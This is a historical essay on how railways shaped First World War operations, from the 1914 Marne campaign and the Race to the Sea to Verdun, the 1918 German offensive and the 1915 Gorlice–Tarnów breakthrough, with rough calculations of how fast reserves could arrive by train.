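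On the night of 7 September, Gallieni sent about 600 Paris taxis to carry soldiers 50 km to Nanteuil-le-Haudouin. Most of the men belonged to IV Corps and had just arrived by train. Taxis, lorries and trains together delivered about 6,000 soldiers that night, or 4% of the Sixth Army's 150,000. A French goods wagon held 40 men, so without their horses and guns, all 6,000 would have fitted into three trains. Gallieni himself thought people exaggerated the taxis' importance. Porte, in *Transports ferroviaires et automobiles*, a short history published by the French defense ministry, calls the episode famous but in many respects anecdotal.

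### Inside and outside the bend

The French could make such transfers more easily than the Germans because of the shape of the front. The line ran north from the Swiss border along the Vosges and past Nancy to Verdun, where it turned sharply west. By 5 September it dipped south from Verdun toward Vitry-le-François, passed the marshes of Saint-Gond and the Grand Morin river, and ended near Meaux, east of Paris. The French were inside the bend at Verdun, so a train from Nancy to Paris could cut across it, a distance of about 280 km in a straight line.

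German troops in Lorraine had to go around the outside, since their through route was still the single-track line through Liège and Brussels to Cambrai. That route is about 400 km from Metz, even measured in straight lines between the cities. The men would then have had to walk about another 120 km to the Ourcq, the small river north-east of Paris where Maunoury attacked.

By 5 September, German troops had reached Châlons and the area around Vitry, on the main line from Paris to Nancy, so French trains had to use lines farther south, such as the one through Chaumont and Troyes. The French had also lost the main lateral lines in the north (Lepage, 2014, *Dans les embarras de Rouen*). But the longer routes added only a few hours to a train's journey.

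France therefore had interior lines between Lorraine and Paris, but not everywhere. In the war as a whole, Germany held the central position between France and Russia, and Porte points out that it moved divisions by rail between the western, Russian, Balkan and Italian fronts for four years. On the Marne, the Germans had advanced into a pocket between Paris and Verdun, and could sometimes move across it faster than the French could move around it. When Maunoury attacked, Kluck's troops marched back from south of the Marne to face him in about two days, which was barely enough time for a French corps to board its trains.

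### Why Moltke left his left wing in Lorraine

About 331,000 German soldiers were on the left wing, in Alsace and Lorraine. Schlieffen had wanted to keep that wing small and on the defensive. By the end of August, Moltke was worried about the gaps opening between his armies farther west, and Tuchman says in *The Guns of August* that he thought guiltily of Schlieffen's advice. But he had committed the left wing to a battle for the Moselle, and the chance of breaking through the French fortress line still tempted him. After a breakthrough, the two German wings could surround the French.

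Moltke also had poor information. On 30 August he sent an artillery expert, Major Bauer, to inspect the front in Lorraine. Bauer found no agreed plan, and officers gave him conflicting opinions. Some pointed out that French divisions were leaving. That could mean that the French in Lorraine were now weak enough to beat, or that they were about to become dangerous somewhere else. Moltke let the attacks continue. In Tuchman's account, Kluck meanwhile assumed that these attacks were pinning down the French in the east.

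According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the railway through Belgium could not have brought anything close to half of the German left wing to the right wing in time to help it win. After carrying the right wing's ordinary supplies, the line had room for perhaps 23 more trains a day. A corps needed 109 trains, so sending one off would have taken nearly five days. With the rail journey and five or six days of marching from Cambrai, the corps would have needed about 11 days to reach the Ourcq.

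If Moltke had given the order on 26 August, after the defeat at Charmes, one corps could have arrived by rail around 6 September and a second around 11 September. Even these dates assume that trains could already reach Cambrai on the 26th, when Kluck was fighting the British at Le Cateau, 23 km away. Marching the roughly 245 km from Metz around the north of Verdun to Château-Thierry would also have taken 11 days at the standard pace, and several corps could have marched at once if they had found room among the supply columns of three armies.

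So the detour made a transfer slow but not impossible. Moltke had to decide by about 26 August, when his armies seemed to be winning everywhere else. By the time Bauer went to Lorraine, it was probably too late. Moltke did order part of the left wing to Belgium and northern France on 5 September, but those troops reached the Aisne only after the Battle of the Marne.

Moltke had meanwhile sent the Guard Reserve Corps, from Bülow's army, and XI Corps, from Hausen's, to East Prussia in late August, along with a cavalry division. They arrived after the Germans had beaten the Russians at Tannenberg, so they missed both that battle and the Marne. One corps might have stood in the gap between Kluck and Bülow on 7 September, and the other might have helped Hausen break Foch's line on the 9th. Weapons and Warfare raises the same two possibilities but names the wrong corps, III and IX, which stayed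 in France with Kluck. Keeping the Guard Reserve and XI Corps was Moltke's easiest alternative because they were already on the right wing and would have needed no trains, although he would have had to feed them at the end of a failing supply line.

### The battle

On 3 September Gallieni learned that Kluck was passing east of Paris instead of attacking it. The next morning he told Maunoury to prepare to march against the German flank, and pressed Joffre by telephone to make this the start of a general offensive. Franchet d'Espèrey, the new commander of the Fifth Army, had worked out a similar plan with the British. That evening Joffre ordered all the armies on his left to attack on 6 September.

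The fighting began on 5 September, a day early, when Maunoury's leading troops ran into the German IV Reserve Corps, which Kluck had left near the Ourcq to guard his flank. Its commander, Hans von Gronau, was badly outnumbered, but he attacked, held the French off for a day and gave Kluck warning. Kluck then turned most of his army to face west, which stopped Maunoury but opened a gap of about 50 km between Kluck's army and Bülow's.

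The British and part of the Fifth Army moved into the gap. Farther east, Hausen's men attacked Foch before dawn on 8 September with bayonets and no artillery preparation. They drove him back 13 km before exhaustion stopped them. On the morning of 9 September, a German attack was also forcing back the northern end of Maunoury's line. But by then the British were across the Marne and Bülow had ordered a retreat, and Kluck then retreated too.

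### Kluck, Hentsch and the British

Kluck's decision to turn south-east took his army past Paris with its flank exposed, and many histories trace the German defeat to it. He turned because Bülow had asked for help after a French counterattack at Guise on 29 August, and because going west of Paris would have left an even wider gap between their armies. The turn became dangerous because a French army was outside Paris to take advantage of it. Gallieni and Joffre deserve credit for seeing the opportunity, but four of the nine divisions they had for the purpose had come from the east by rail in August, and two more were arriving.

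The French rail transfers also helped widen the gap between Kluck's and Bülow's armies. The two commanders were on bad terms and coordinated poorly, and Moltke, in Luxembourg, was almost out of touch with both. But the gap became so wide because Kluck had to bring his troops back to the Ourcq to fight Maunoury, whose army had been assembled partly by rail.

The decision to retreat is a separate matter. On 8 September Moltke sent his intelligence officer, Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, to tour the armies by car. At Bülow's headquarters that evening, Hentsch heard that the Second Army was close to collapse. The next day he told Kluck's chief of staff, Kuhl, that the First Army had to retreat, and claimed Moltke's authority for the order. Many Germans later blamed him for throwing away a victory. Herwig quotes a claim that Germany would have won a ceasefire within two weeks if Hentsch's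 car had hit a tree. Nobody can settle exactly what Moltke had authorized Hentsch to do, because Moltke never put the orders in writing. The only document from the time is a report Hentsch wrote on 15 September, when he had good reason to defend himself.

Hentsch probably mattered less than his critics claimed. Bülow had pulled back his right wing on 7 September, and on the morning of the 9th he ordered a further withdrawal without knowing what Kluck would do. If Kluck had stayed, he would have had Maunoury in front of him and the British behind him. He might still have beaten Maunoury first, as Kuhl believed at the time, and the attack that morning was going well. A bolder staff officer might therefore have prolonged the battle by a day or two, at the risk of losing the First Army.

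The British also contributed, though they were slow to use their opportunity. They outnumbered the Germans in the gap by about ten to one, yet advanced only 40 km in three days. They ended 6 September 12 km short of their objectives, with only seven men killed. But Bülow and Hentsch were reacting to the direction of the British advance, and its speed hardly mattered to them. The British had depended on French railways too. Lepage counts 340 trains that carried 115,000 soldiers and 4,400 officers from the Channel ports to the front in August. A further division landed at Saint-Nazaire, on the Atlantic coast, but the French instructions for moving it to the front by rail are dated 9 September, so it came too late for the battle.

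### Numbers on each part of the front

On 6 September about 980,000 French and 100,000 British soldiers faced 750,000 Germans between Paris and Verdun. Railways do not explain most of the Allies' numerical advantage. Even without the Sixth Army, the Allies would still have had some 930,000 men. Germany's losses and detachments during August also contributed.

The effect of the trains is clearer for Kluck's army alone. It had 128 battalions, and the French and British opposite it had 191. A French division had 12 battalions, so the six divisions that came by rail from the east would account for 72 of the 191, assuming that the count includes IV Corps. Without those divisions, the Allies would have had 119 battalions against Kluck's 128, a slight disadvantage instead of a three-to-two advantage, on the one part of the front where Joffre was trying to get around the German flank.

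The French Fifth and Ninth Armies had 268 battalions against 134 under Bülow and Hausen, and most of the French troops had arrived on foot. Foch was still losing ground on 8 September. Many of the German units, though tired, could beat a larger French force in a direct fight. Numbers alone therefore did not decide the battle, and the six divisions mattered mainly because of where they were.

This makes the railway one of the main causes of the victory. The journalist Jean de Pierrefeu, whom Lepage quotes, wrote that the officers who ran the trains had won the victory as much as the strategists had, though less than the soldiers. That seems about right, since the railway brought Joffre the army outside Paris, but he also needed Kluck to march past it and the British to turn around after two weeks of retreat.

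### If the trains had not run

If Joffre had left VII Corps, IV Corps and the two reserve divisions in the east, or had made them walk, Maunoury would have had three divisions outside Paris on 5 September, two of them badly battered, plus any territorials Gallieni could spare. That force might have worried Gronau, but Kluck would not have needed to bring most of his army back to the Ourcq to deal with it. The gap between Kluck and Bülow would have stayed narrower, and they could have attacked the French Fifth Army together.

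Joffre would probably not have fought on the Marne under those conditions. He had already put off his offensive twice, and on 1 September he had ordered the retreat to continue, if necessary, to the Seine and the Aube, about 50 km farther south. There the Germans would have been some 200 km beyond their railhead, instead of 160 km. French troops coming on foot from Alsace and Lorraine would have begun to arrive within a week, and the battle might then have taken place in mid-September, against an even more exhausted enemy. This fits the view of Tappen and van Creveld that the German offensive was close to its limit in any case.

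But a longer retreat would have exposed Paris. Its outer forts were old and formed a ring of nearly 160 km, much too long for Gallieni's garrison to hold everywhere. The Germans would have had to wait several days for their heavy artillery, and they might have preferred to pursue the French armies first, as they did in reality. If they had taken the city, however, they would have captured the junction where most of the main French railway lines met. The French could still have moved troops between east and west, but only by long detours through central France, and the Germans would have had a much better supply network once they had repaired the lines behind them.

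## From the Race to the Sea to the trench stalemate

When the Germans dug in on the Aisne, the front still ended in open country to the north-west, and each side tried to outflank the other there. For the next month, Joffre and Erich von Falkenhayn, who had replaced Moltke as German chief of staff, sent troops north by rail, and each attempt ran into newly arrived enemy troops. Historians call this the Race to the Sea, though the History Trust of South Australia's *Race to the Sea* points out that the name is a little misleading, because the armies were trying to outflank each other and reached the coast only after every attempt had failed.

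### Outflanking by rail

Joffre made the first move, according to History of War's *Race to the Sea, 15 September-14 October 1914*. He sent Maunoury's Sixth Army up the Oise, but Maunoury kept to the bank nearer the Germans and did not cross until 17 September. By then Kluck had moved his right wing over the river, and the French advance stalled. Joffre and Falkenhayn next brought whole armies from Lorraine. The French Second Army, under General Édouard de Castelnau, gathered south of Amiens and tried to turn the German flank in Picardy between 22 and 26 September. Meanwhile, the French Sixth Army attacked Kluck to hold him in place. Falkenhayn was preparing much the same maneuver, according to Mental Floss, and the two flanking forces blocked each other.

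Railways made this result likely. A flanking force had to get off its trains behind its own front and then march around the end of the enemy's line. While it marched, the enemy could unload troops anywhere in its path. Both sides attacked and defended by turns, and the railways gave more help to whichever side was in danger at the time.

The French moves were very large. Lepage counts about 2,250 loaded trains between 11 September and 13 November, an average of 35 a day, and more than 6,000 trains including empty ones. At 30 trains to a division, the loaded trains could have carried 75 divisions, though some carried cavalry and other troops. Moving the original British corps from the Aisne area to the country north of Arras took 278 trains, enough to fill a single line for almost six days. Another 202 trains brought Indian troops north from Marseille.

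Before the war, French planners had fixed every train's path on ten lines running toward the frontier, and nobody could change the timetable once mobilization began. This system was no use for chasing an open flank, so Joffre's railway staff now ran trains across the country instead of toward the border and changed their destinations as the fighting moved.

The French fought the Race to the Sea with a damaged rail network that had already lost its main lateral lines in the north. The northern railway company had also lost thousands of wagons in the August retreat and left 12,000 employees behind, because nobody had told them to leave. The French army did some of the damage itself. As the Germans entered Amiens on 30 August, French engineers blew up six of the twelve arches of a viaduct at Poix, on the line from Rouen. Lepage calls this useless, since the Germans left the next day. Other demolitions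 closed the main line from Paris to Lille, and for a time only one route connected Paris with the area south of Amiens.

The Germans nearly made things worse. On the night of 17 September, twelve soldiers in three cars slipped through the French lines with a carload of explosives and killed a gendarme at a roadblock. They were heading for the railway bridge at Oissel, near Rouen, where two lines that carried most of the traffic from the south met. A French patrol stopped them before they reached the bridge.

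German troops coming from Lorraine still had to go around through Belgium. Lepage believes that this detour let the Allies reach the North Sea first and save Calais and Dunkirk. The route's limited capacity was probably a bigger problem than the extra distance. At 30 km/h, a detour of 200 km adds about seven hours to a train's journey, and the French were making detours too. But in early September the German route could take at most 40 trains a day, including all the supplies for the right wing, while the French were running almost that many loaded trains for their transfers alone. German engineers must have improved the route during the autumn, so the difference would have shrunk.

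The French advantage in railways may have saved the Channel ports, but the Germans kept up well enough to block every Allied attempt to get around them, and they took Lille on 13 October. By the middle of October the two lines of trenches ran for 440 miles, from Switzerland to the North Sea.

### Marching men against trains

With no flank left to go around, an attacker needed a breakthrough to win, meaning an advance through the enemy's prepared positions into open ground. His men had to achieve this on foot, over shelled ground, before the defender could bring up enough reserves by train to close the hole.

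Suppose the defender has one division in reserve, 200 km away, with one railway line to itself. The division fills 30 trains, half as many as a two-division corps. At the standard French rate and speed, sending off the trains takes 15 hours and the journey takes 7, so the last men arrive about 22 hours after the first train leaves. The other times in the table are rough assumptions. They include a long march at the end because stations near the front were within range of enemy guns.

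| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| News of the attack reaches headquarters, and orders reach the division | 6 |
| Loading a train | 3 |
| Sending off 30 trains | 15 |
| Journey of 200 km | 7 |
| Unloading | 3 |
| March of 20 km from the station | 5 |
| **Whole division in place** | **39** |

The first trainload can be in position after about 24 hours. If more divisions follow on the same line, another one arrives every 15 hours, so the last men of the *n*th division are in place after roughly

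24 + 15*n* hours.

One rail line could deliver three divisions within three days, and two lines could deliver six. Early warning helps even more than extra track. Splitting the first division between two lines would save about seven and a half hours, while learning of the attack a day in advance would save 24.

If the defender's positions were 10 km deep, infantry crossing empty fields would get through them in two and a half hours, before the reserve division had received its orders. Trains therefore cannot stop an attack unless something else slows it down first.

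The attacker has to average about 6 km a day to get through before the whole reserve division arrives by rail. If the reserves had to walk the 200 km at 25 km a day, they would need more than eight days, and the attacker could get through in time at only 1.2 km a day. With these assumptions, railways change the outcome for an attacker who advances between 1.2 and 6 km a day.

Most attacks on the Western Front between 1915 and 1917 were much slower than that. Roads to the Great War (2023) reports that in the sector the Germans attacked in March 1918, earlier battles lasting a month had gained only a few hundred yards. An advance of 500 yards in 30 days averages about 15 metres a day, and at that rate it would take nearly two years to cross 10 km. Attackers often took most of their ground at the start, but even if they had taken all 500 yards in the first hour, they would have been less than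 half a kilometre from their own trenches when the trains came in.

These attacks were so slow that the defender could have won the race on foot, so railways were not the reason the first assault got stuck. They still mattered because a battle that lasted for months wore out divisions and used up shells, and trains brought replacements for both.

The attacker also used trains and often brought up reserves just as fast, but those reserves could ride only as far as the old front line. From there the infantry had to walk across ground cratered by both armies' shells, and the guns and ammunition had to follow. The defender, meanwhile, was falling back toward roads and railways that still worked.

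In February 1917 Sir Douglas Haig, who commanded the British army in France, refused to commit to a joint spring offensive until the French gave him more trains. He complained that the northern railway company put commercial traffic first. According to Lepage, the French replaced the company's director, gave it more men and equipment, and raised military traffic on its lines by 60%. The French attack on the Chemin des Dames, a ridge north of the Aisne, still failed, while the British gained somewhat more ground around Arras. More trains could help an army prepare an offensive, but its troops still had to advance beyond the end of the track, which was harder.

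### Verdun, where the defender lacked railways

The fortress city of Verdun is a useful check on the argument that railways favoured the defender, because the attacker had the better railways there. *Verdun 1916* (Bernède, 2006) explains that the German staff, thinking in terms of rail, saw the city as a bulge in the French line with poor connections to the rear. It was also far from the British and close to the German base at Metz. The Germans had four railways behind their front, which the French had built before the war. They added narrow-gauge lines through the marshy plain and brought in more than a thousand guns, 640 of them heavy or very heavy.

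The French could not rely on either of the two main railway lines to Verdun. The Germans had cut the one along the Meuse valley in September 1914, and their artillery could reach the other at Aubréville, west of the city. That left a local narrow-gauge railway, the Meusien, and a secondary road from Bar-le-Duc, about 60 km to the south. In early 1915 the French studied a bypass around Aubréville but gave other sectors priority. They widened the road to seven metres, enough for three vehicles abreast, and rebuilt the Meusien. Over a year, the railway's traffic rose from 10,000 tonnes a month to between 25,000 and 30,000.

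The German preparations were hard to hide. French intelligence officers had aerial photographs of the new narrow-gauge lines and reports of unusual activity at the stations. But the operations staff at Joffre's headquarters thought Verdun was a feint and the main attack would come in Champagne. Castelnau, by now Joffre's deputy, took the threat more seriously. On 20 February 1916 he ordered XX Corps from the Vosges to Bar-le-Duc, and the German bombardment began the next morning.

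XX Corps began to leave its trains around Bar-le-Duc on 22 February. In the calculation above, the first train would have unloaded about 13 hours after the division received its orders. In practice this took at least a day, perhaps closer to two, and Bar-le-Duc was still a long way from the fighting. Castelnau's decision not to wait for the bombardment therefore mattered a great deal, because waiting would have delayed the corps by a day.

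German shells stopped traffic at Aubréville on the first day. One of the two tracks was working again by about ten that night, but then a locomotive hit a shell hole and derailed, and the line did not fully reopen until 3 March. Even after that, it carried at most a dozen trains a night.

Lorries filled the gap. Two days before the attack, Captain Doumenc of the army's motor service had offered to move 12,000 men and 2,000 tonnes of freight a day if his service had complete control of the road, according to the Musée du génie's *Le rôle du Génie dans la logistique de la bataille de Verdun*. The French banned horses from the road and stationed traffic officers at every junction. When drivers could not tow a broken-down lorry, they pushed it into the ditch. The service soon had 3,900 vehicles and about 9,000 men.

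By Bernède's figures, the road had carried some 54,000 tonnes of ammunition and equipment and 263,000 men by 22 March. That is about 1,800 tonnes and 8,800 men a day over 30 days, so Doumenc nearly delivered the freight he had promised. During the whole battle, 65 divisions went up to Verdun on this road, which the French later named the Voie Sacrée, or Sacred Way.

The road was a laborious substitute for a railway. A thaw on 28 February turned the surface to mud. During the battle, about 10,000 older reservists shovelled more than 700,000 tonnes of stone from roadside quarries under the wheels of passing vehicles. Drivers worked up to 18 hours a day for more than ten days at a time, and a shortage of tyres almost stopped the traffic.

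Within two weeks of the attack, French engineers began building a new standard-gauge line, 57 km long and out of reach of the German guns. It opened fully in June and could take 60 trains a day. The Musée du génie estimates that it carried three times as much freight as the road and ten times as much as the Meusien. By that measure, the road had carried as much as about 20 trains a day, using thousands of lorries and nearly 20,000 men. Once the line opened, the army could send many of the lorries to the Somme.

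The Meusien supplied Verdun alongside the more famous road, and could bring 60% of the army's food and 80% of its fodder. Most of the men and shells still came to the Bar-le-Duc area by rail, and lorries took them the last 60 km. Over that distance a lorry is hardly slower than a train, counting the time spent loading and waiting. The Germans had tried to use lorries in the same way in August 1914, but over distances more than twice as long and on unprepared roads. The French at Verdun had a year to widen a road on ground they controlled.

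Verdun shows that a defender with poor local railways can hold if he has good ones a day's drive away. It is weaker evidence about breakthroughs, because Falkenhayn seems to have mainly wanted to break French morale and make the government give up the war.

### March 1918, when the Germans got through

The Germans came much closer to a breakthrough two years later. Russia had left the war, and Germany had moved 44 divisions to the west, giving it at least 188 there against 163 British, French and American infantry divisions and 12 Belgian ones. General Erich Ludendorff, who directed German operations, hoped to break through the British front, roll the British up against the sea and then turn on the French. His staff assembled the guns and troops for this attack, Operation Michael, without the Allies discovering exactly where it would come. German artillery fired more than three million shells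 on 21 March, the first day.

The British facing the Germans had fewer than half as many men and guns. According to *1918*, a book chapter on that year's German offensives, the attackers advanced 5 km on the first day, 5 km on the second and 16 km on the third. Their pace over the first two days was almost exactly the pace at which the race between infantry and trains becomes close. By then the French staff believed the British Fifth Army had ceased to exist.

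A month before the attack, Haig and Philippe Pétain, the French commander-in-chief, had agreed to send each other reserves and had arranged the transport. Pétain alerted the first three French divisions just before midnight on 21 March. They came by lorry from close behind the front and arrived by the afternoon of the 22nd. Seven more divisions arrived on the 23rd, four of them by rail. Eight arrived on the 25th, six of them by rail, followed by three on the 26th, seven on the 27th and four on the 28th. In all, about 30 French divisions reached the battle within eight days of the start of the attack.

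The timing fits the earlier calculation fairly well. Haig did not ask for French help until the morning of 22 March, so the delay before orders went out was closer to 24 hours than to the 6 in the table. With a 24-hour delay, the first division to travel by train would be in place after 57 hours, on the afternoon of the 23rd. The match is partly luck, since the real divisions came from different distances and over several rail lines.

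Many of these troops came without their artillery, and commanders sent them into the gaps in small units as soon as they reached the front. The British complained about the missing artillery, but waiting for it would have left the gaps open. Between 21 and 31 March the French lost 20,175 men killed or missing and 37,278 wounded.

Pétain and Haig also disagreed about how to use the reserves. Pétain worried about Paris, and Haig was thinking of retreating toward the Channel ports, so their armies were likely to separate. On 26 March the Allied governments asked Foch to coordinate them. He insisted on holding Amiens, where the main railway lines behind the British front met. Pétain had been willing to defend a line farther south and lose the railways east of the city.

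Foch had good reason to care about Amiens, since it was one of two rail yards the British depended on heavily. Roads to the Great War's *Railroads* (2026) suggests that the Germans missed a great opportunity there. They got their guns close enough to shell a junction on the outskirts, but the reserves stopped them short of the city.

Ludendorff ended the offensive on 5 April. His armies had advanced 40 miles and taken more than a thousand square miles, and each side had lost about a quarter of a million men. By then the Germans had supply problems of their own, because they were crossing the old Somme battlefield, where two years of shelling had ruined the ground. They also had poor transport and few reserves, according to World History Encyclopedia's *German Spring Offensive*, and their front-line troops were tired and underfed.

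Distance was only part of the reason the Germans stopped in 1918. A wagon covering 25 km a day could make the round trip to the old front line, 64 km back, in about five days. In 1914 First Army had kept advancing with its railhead more than twice as far away, but it was marching through farmland with crops and usable roads, against an enemy that was mostly retreating. In 1918 the German troops were leaving their supplies behind while fresh French divisions arrived ahead of them. Each problem made the other worse, since every day the Germans waited for shells gave the French another day to unload trains.

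Others blame Ludendorff's planning. Paier's *The German Offensives, 1918* stresses the broken terrain and the lack of any operational goal after the first breakthrough. Both criticisms are fair, and a determined push for Amiens might have done more damage than the advance on a broad front. But the Germans would still have had to get there before the French, who were arriving at a rate of four divisions a day.

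Allied reserves were also limited. To cover both the British front and his own, Foch left only 46 French and three American divisions to hold the trenches from the Oise to Switzerland, with 12 more behind them. Railways let him use the same reserves in several places in turn, but not at the same time. Ludendorff understood this and planned his third offensive that spring, against the French on the Aisne, as a diversion to draw reserves away from the British.

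By this stage the French had combined the two methods they had used at Verdun. Trains moved whole corps over long distances, and lorries carried single divisions from the stations to the gaps. The motor service could move a fifth of the French army's divisions in a few days, and the railways ran trains on lateral lines as far back as the Loire. When the Allies began to advance that summer, they in turn found that the retreating enemy had wrecked the railways. Between 27 August and the armistice on 11 November, lorries moved 108 Allied divisions and trains only 70.

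### Why the front stayed still

March 1918 also helps to separate railways from the other causes of the stalemate. The defenders had railways, yet the Germans got through the trenches on the first day, where so many earlier attackers had failed, because they had surprise, a huge number of guns and divisions trained in new tactics. But they could not turn the breakthrough into a victory before the reserves came. Railways therefore better explain why attackers could not exploit a breakthrough than why they could not make one.

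Firepower better explains the first failure. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* notes that machine guns tended to favor the defense. Men in a trench could fire them at men walking in the open, and barbed wire kept the attackers in front of the guns for longer. Artillery probably mattered more than either, although it helped both sides. Attackers could use it to destroy wire and trenches, but this took days of firing, which revealed where the attack would come and churned up the ground their own men had to cross.

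Artillery on this scale also depended on railways. The British army in France fired 3.4 million tonnes of shells during the war, according to 1914-1918-online, and heavier guns fired a growing share. Field guns and light howitzers accounted for three-quarters of the tonnage in 1914 but only a third by early 1918. British supply lines almost broke down during the Somme offensive of 1916, and the army had to reorganize them before its guns could keep up the far heavier fire of 1917. Some guns also travelled by rail. France had no railway guns with its field armies in 1914 and 293 at the end of the war, according to a French Ministry of Defence history. So it makes little sense to treat shells and railways as separate causes of the stalemate.

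Poor communications slowed both sides, though generally the attacker more, and made it hard to use a success quickly. An attacking battalion had to lay its telephone cable across the battlefield, where shells cut it, or send runners back with news that was hours old. Generals often learned that their men had found a gap only after the enemy had closed it. The defender's telephone lines ran back over his own ground and usually lasted longer, but he too could be badly informed. On the night of 21 March 1918, after Haig's troops had lost 5 km, he wrote in his diary that the day's results did them great credit. He did not get a clearer picture until the next morning.

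The remaining factor is the number of troops. In March 1918 the Germans and the Allies each had about one division for every 4 km of a 440-mile (710 km) front. At that density an attacker rarely found a thinly held stretch, and the defender had troops nearby to slow him while others came from farther away. An army could not keep so many men in one place for long without trains. At the British rate of 20 wagons a day for each division, the 175 Allied divisions needed about 88 trains a day for food, fodder and other routine supplies, excluding shells.

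Railways therefore had two effects. They brought up reserves to stop the rare attack that got through, and they supplied millions of men and their guns on a short front, which helped make such attacks rare. The second effect was less dramatic but may have been more important. Without machine guns and artillery, an attacker could have crossed the trenches hours before the first train arrived. But the armies also needed railways to hold a continuous line so thickly and keep their guns firing for months. On the Eastern Front, where the line was much longer and the armies were less densely packed, the same weapons left far more room for movement.

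## Two attacks that railways did not stop: Gorlice–Tarnów in 1915 and France in 1940

In May 1915 the German and Austrian armies broke through the Russian front in Galicia, the Austrian province north of the Carpathian mountains, and kept advancing until September. The Russians had railways behind them, but their reserves came too late to close the gap. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks, although France had some of the best military railways in Europe.

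### Massing the attack at Gorlice

By April 1915 Russia occupied most of Galicia, and Austria-Hungary seemed likely to collapse under one more attack. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austrian chief of staff, had thought of asking Germany for four divisions. On 13 April the German command decided to send four corps, twice the force Conrad had in mind, though Falkenhayn at first hid this from him, according to Austria-Forum's *The First World War*. They chose a sector east of Cracow, between Gorlice and Tarnów. 1914-1918-online's *Offensive, Gorlice-Tarnow* (2018) explains that the sector's railways allowed a quick build-up, and that the Vistula to the north and the mountains to the south protected the attackers' flanks.

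The German troops began to arrive on 21 April. In the last ten days of the month, eight divisions came over the fairly poor lines south of Cracow, on 60 trains a day (Weapons and Warfare). Britain and France, which had to move their troops by sea, needed six weeks that spring to gather a similar force for their attack on the Dardanelles.

The German general August von Mackensen commanded the attackers' 18 divisions, including the Austrian ones. His own Eleventh Army had 624 guns on a front of 32 km, almost 20 per kilometre. The Russians had 675 guns, but only three were heavy, and before the battle each gun could fire just eight shells a day (Centek and Kułacz, 2018, *The reasons for the successful breakthrough at Gorlice*).

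The Russians had some warning of the attack at Gorlice–Tarnów. German scouts wore Austrian caps because their spiked helmets would have given them away, but by 27 April a Russian divisional commander knew that fresh troops had replaced the Austrians opposite him. The next day the Russian Third Army's chief of staff told his corps commanders about skirmishes with German patrols. According to Austria-Forum, the Russians even learned the date of the attack. This evidence makes it hard to believe Mackensen's claim, in *August von Mackensen on the Opening of the Battle of Gorlice-Tarnow*, that the troop movements took the enemy completely by surprise.

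They therefore had about five days' warning. That would have been enough to bring up six divisions from 200 km away on one railway line of French capacity. But the Third Army did not even move its one large reserve, the III Caucasian Corps, closer to the front. Most of the other spare troops were in the Carpathians, preparing their own attack.

### Why Russian reserves came late

The German and Austrian infantry attacked on 2 May. Defence in Depth's *Forgotten Battles* (2015) describes how each unit had its own reserves behind it and orders to keep going whatever happened to its neighbours. General Radko Dimitriev, who commanded the Third Army, thought that only two or three divisions were attacking his X Corps in the centre. He sent in reinforcements in small groups as they arrived, then used the Caucasian corps to counterattack a much stronger enemy, although it might have delayed the advance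 from a good defensive position. One of his divisions shrank from about 15,000 men to 1,500 in five days. Mackensen had kept a fifth of his force in reserve, and on 5 and 6 May he committed it as complete divisions. Within eight days the Third Army had almost ceased to exist.

Better generalship might have slowed the Germans, but help from farther away would probably still have come too late. In 1916 the Russians needed 23 days to move a corps of two divisions by rail, or two weeks if it had complete priority. At the faster rate, a corps ordered to Gorlice on 27 April would have arrived around 11 May, a day or so after the Third Army was destroyed.

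Even a slow train could travel the whole length of the front in three or four days, so most of the 23 days went on sending the corps off, the N/f in the formula for a rail movement. If a Russian corps filled 60 trains, as a French one did, and took 19 days to dispatch, only about three trains left each day, compared with the 48 a day that a French line could send off.

Part of the reason was a shortage of track. 1914-1918-online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014) counts 13 Russian lines to the western borders, eight of them double-track, against 32 German and Austrian lines, 14 of them double-track. The Russian front was also much longer than the Western Front, so each Russian line served a longer stretch of front.

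Rolling stock was scarcer still, and horses took up much of it. The Russian army kept a million horses, partly because the roads were bad and partly because it still believed in cavalry. In December 1916 their fodder filled 1,850 wagons a day, while the soldiers' food filled 1,095. The army's railway troops were poorly trained, and more than a third of those it had at the start of the war were wholly or partly illiterate. At supreme headquarters, the officer in charge of railways worked in half a railway carriage with two subordinates and a clerk.

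The Russian transport ministry blamed the lack of track and equipment and denied that its railways were badly run. A German troop movement in July 1916 casts some doubt on this. When the Russians broke through on the river Styr, the Germans sent ten divisions there in a week, using 494 troop trains and 98 artillery trains. The lines they used had served the Russian army until the previous summer, and people had thought them hopelessly undeveloped. Germany had more wagons and trained railwaymen to put on them, so the comparison does not prove that Russian management was at fault. Still, a defender could move reserves quickly on the Eastern Front, even over a sparse network.

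The Russians also had fewer reserves to move. With few roads and frequent mud, troops on either side of a breach could rarely get away before the enemy surrounded them. Russian commanders therefore tried to prevent any breach by packing men into the front line, which left fewer to send elsewhere. Weapons and Warfare adds that the generals commanding each part of the front were reluctant to share their reserves.

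Centek and Kułacz credit the victory mostly to Russian deficiencies. They also point out that dense railways usually let either side stop an offensive in France, but that this was impossible in Galicia. On their evidence, the Russians had weak trenches, few shells and almost no heavy guns, and would probably have lost their front line even with excellent railways. Railways do more to explain why the Russians could not form a new line.

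### Nearly 450 km, with the railhead far behind

The Russian high command first ordered a retreat to the river San. The Germans and Austrians broke through there too, and on 21 June the high command ordered its armies out of Galicia. 1914-1918-online estimates that by then the Russians had lost 100,000 men killed or wounded and 250,000 captured, while the Central Powers had lost about 90,000 in total. Warsaw fell in early August and the fortress of Brest-Litovsk at the end of the month. In all, the Central Powers pushed the Russians back nearly 450 km.

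The advance averaged about 3 km a day from May to the end of September. Kluck's army had marched seven times as fast in August 1914. By the rough calculation for the Western Front, an attacker moving at 3 km a day would get through the defences before reserves could arrive on foot, but not before they could arrive by train. The Russians needed 23 days to transfer a corps, and in that time the front moved back almost 70 km on average, so they were in effect defending without a railway.

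The attackers' own railways also limited them. In mid-August 1915, German railway building was still 125 km short of the new front, according to 1914-1918-online. That is slightly more than the 75 miles (120 km) German planners had allowed in 1914, and a horse-drawn wagon would have needed ten days for the round trip. Engineers in Russian territory also had to deal with the broader gauge.

*The Great War*, a popular British history edited by H. W. Wilson, reports that Mackensen advanced only 19 miles (30 km) in the twelve days to 10 August because a Russian railway supplied the defenders faster than his light railway could supply him. A patriotic British history is not the most reliable source on German difficulties, but the account is consistent with the gap of 125 km.

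The advance also did not have to end the war. Falkenhayn did not believe he could win a decisive victory in Russia, and he originally aimed only to reach the San. The Russian army lost an enormous number of men and a great deal of territory, but most of the army escaped.

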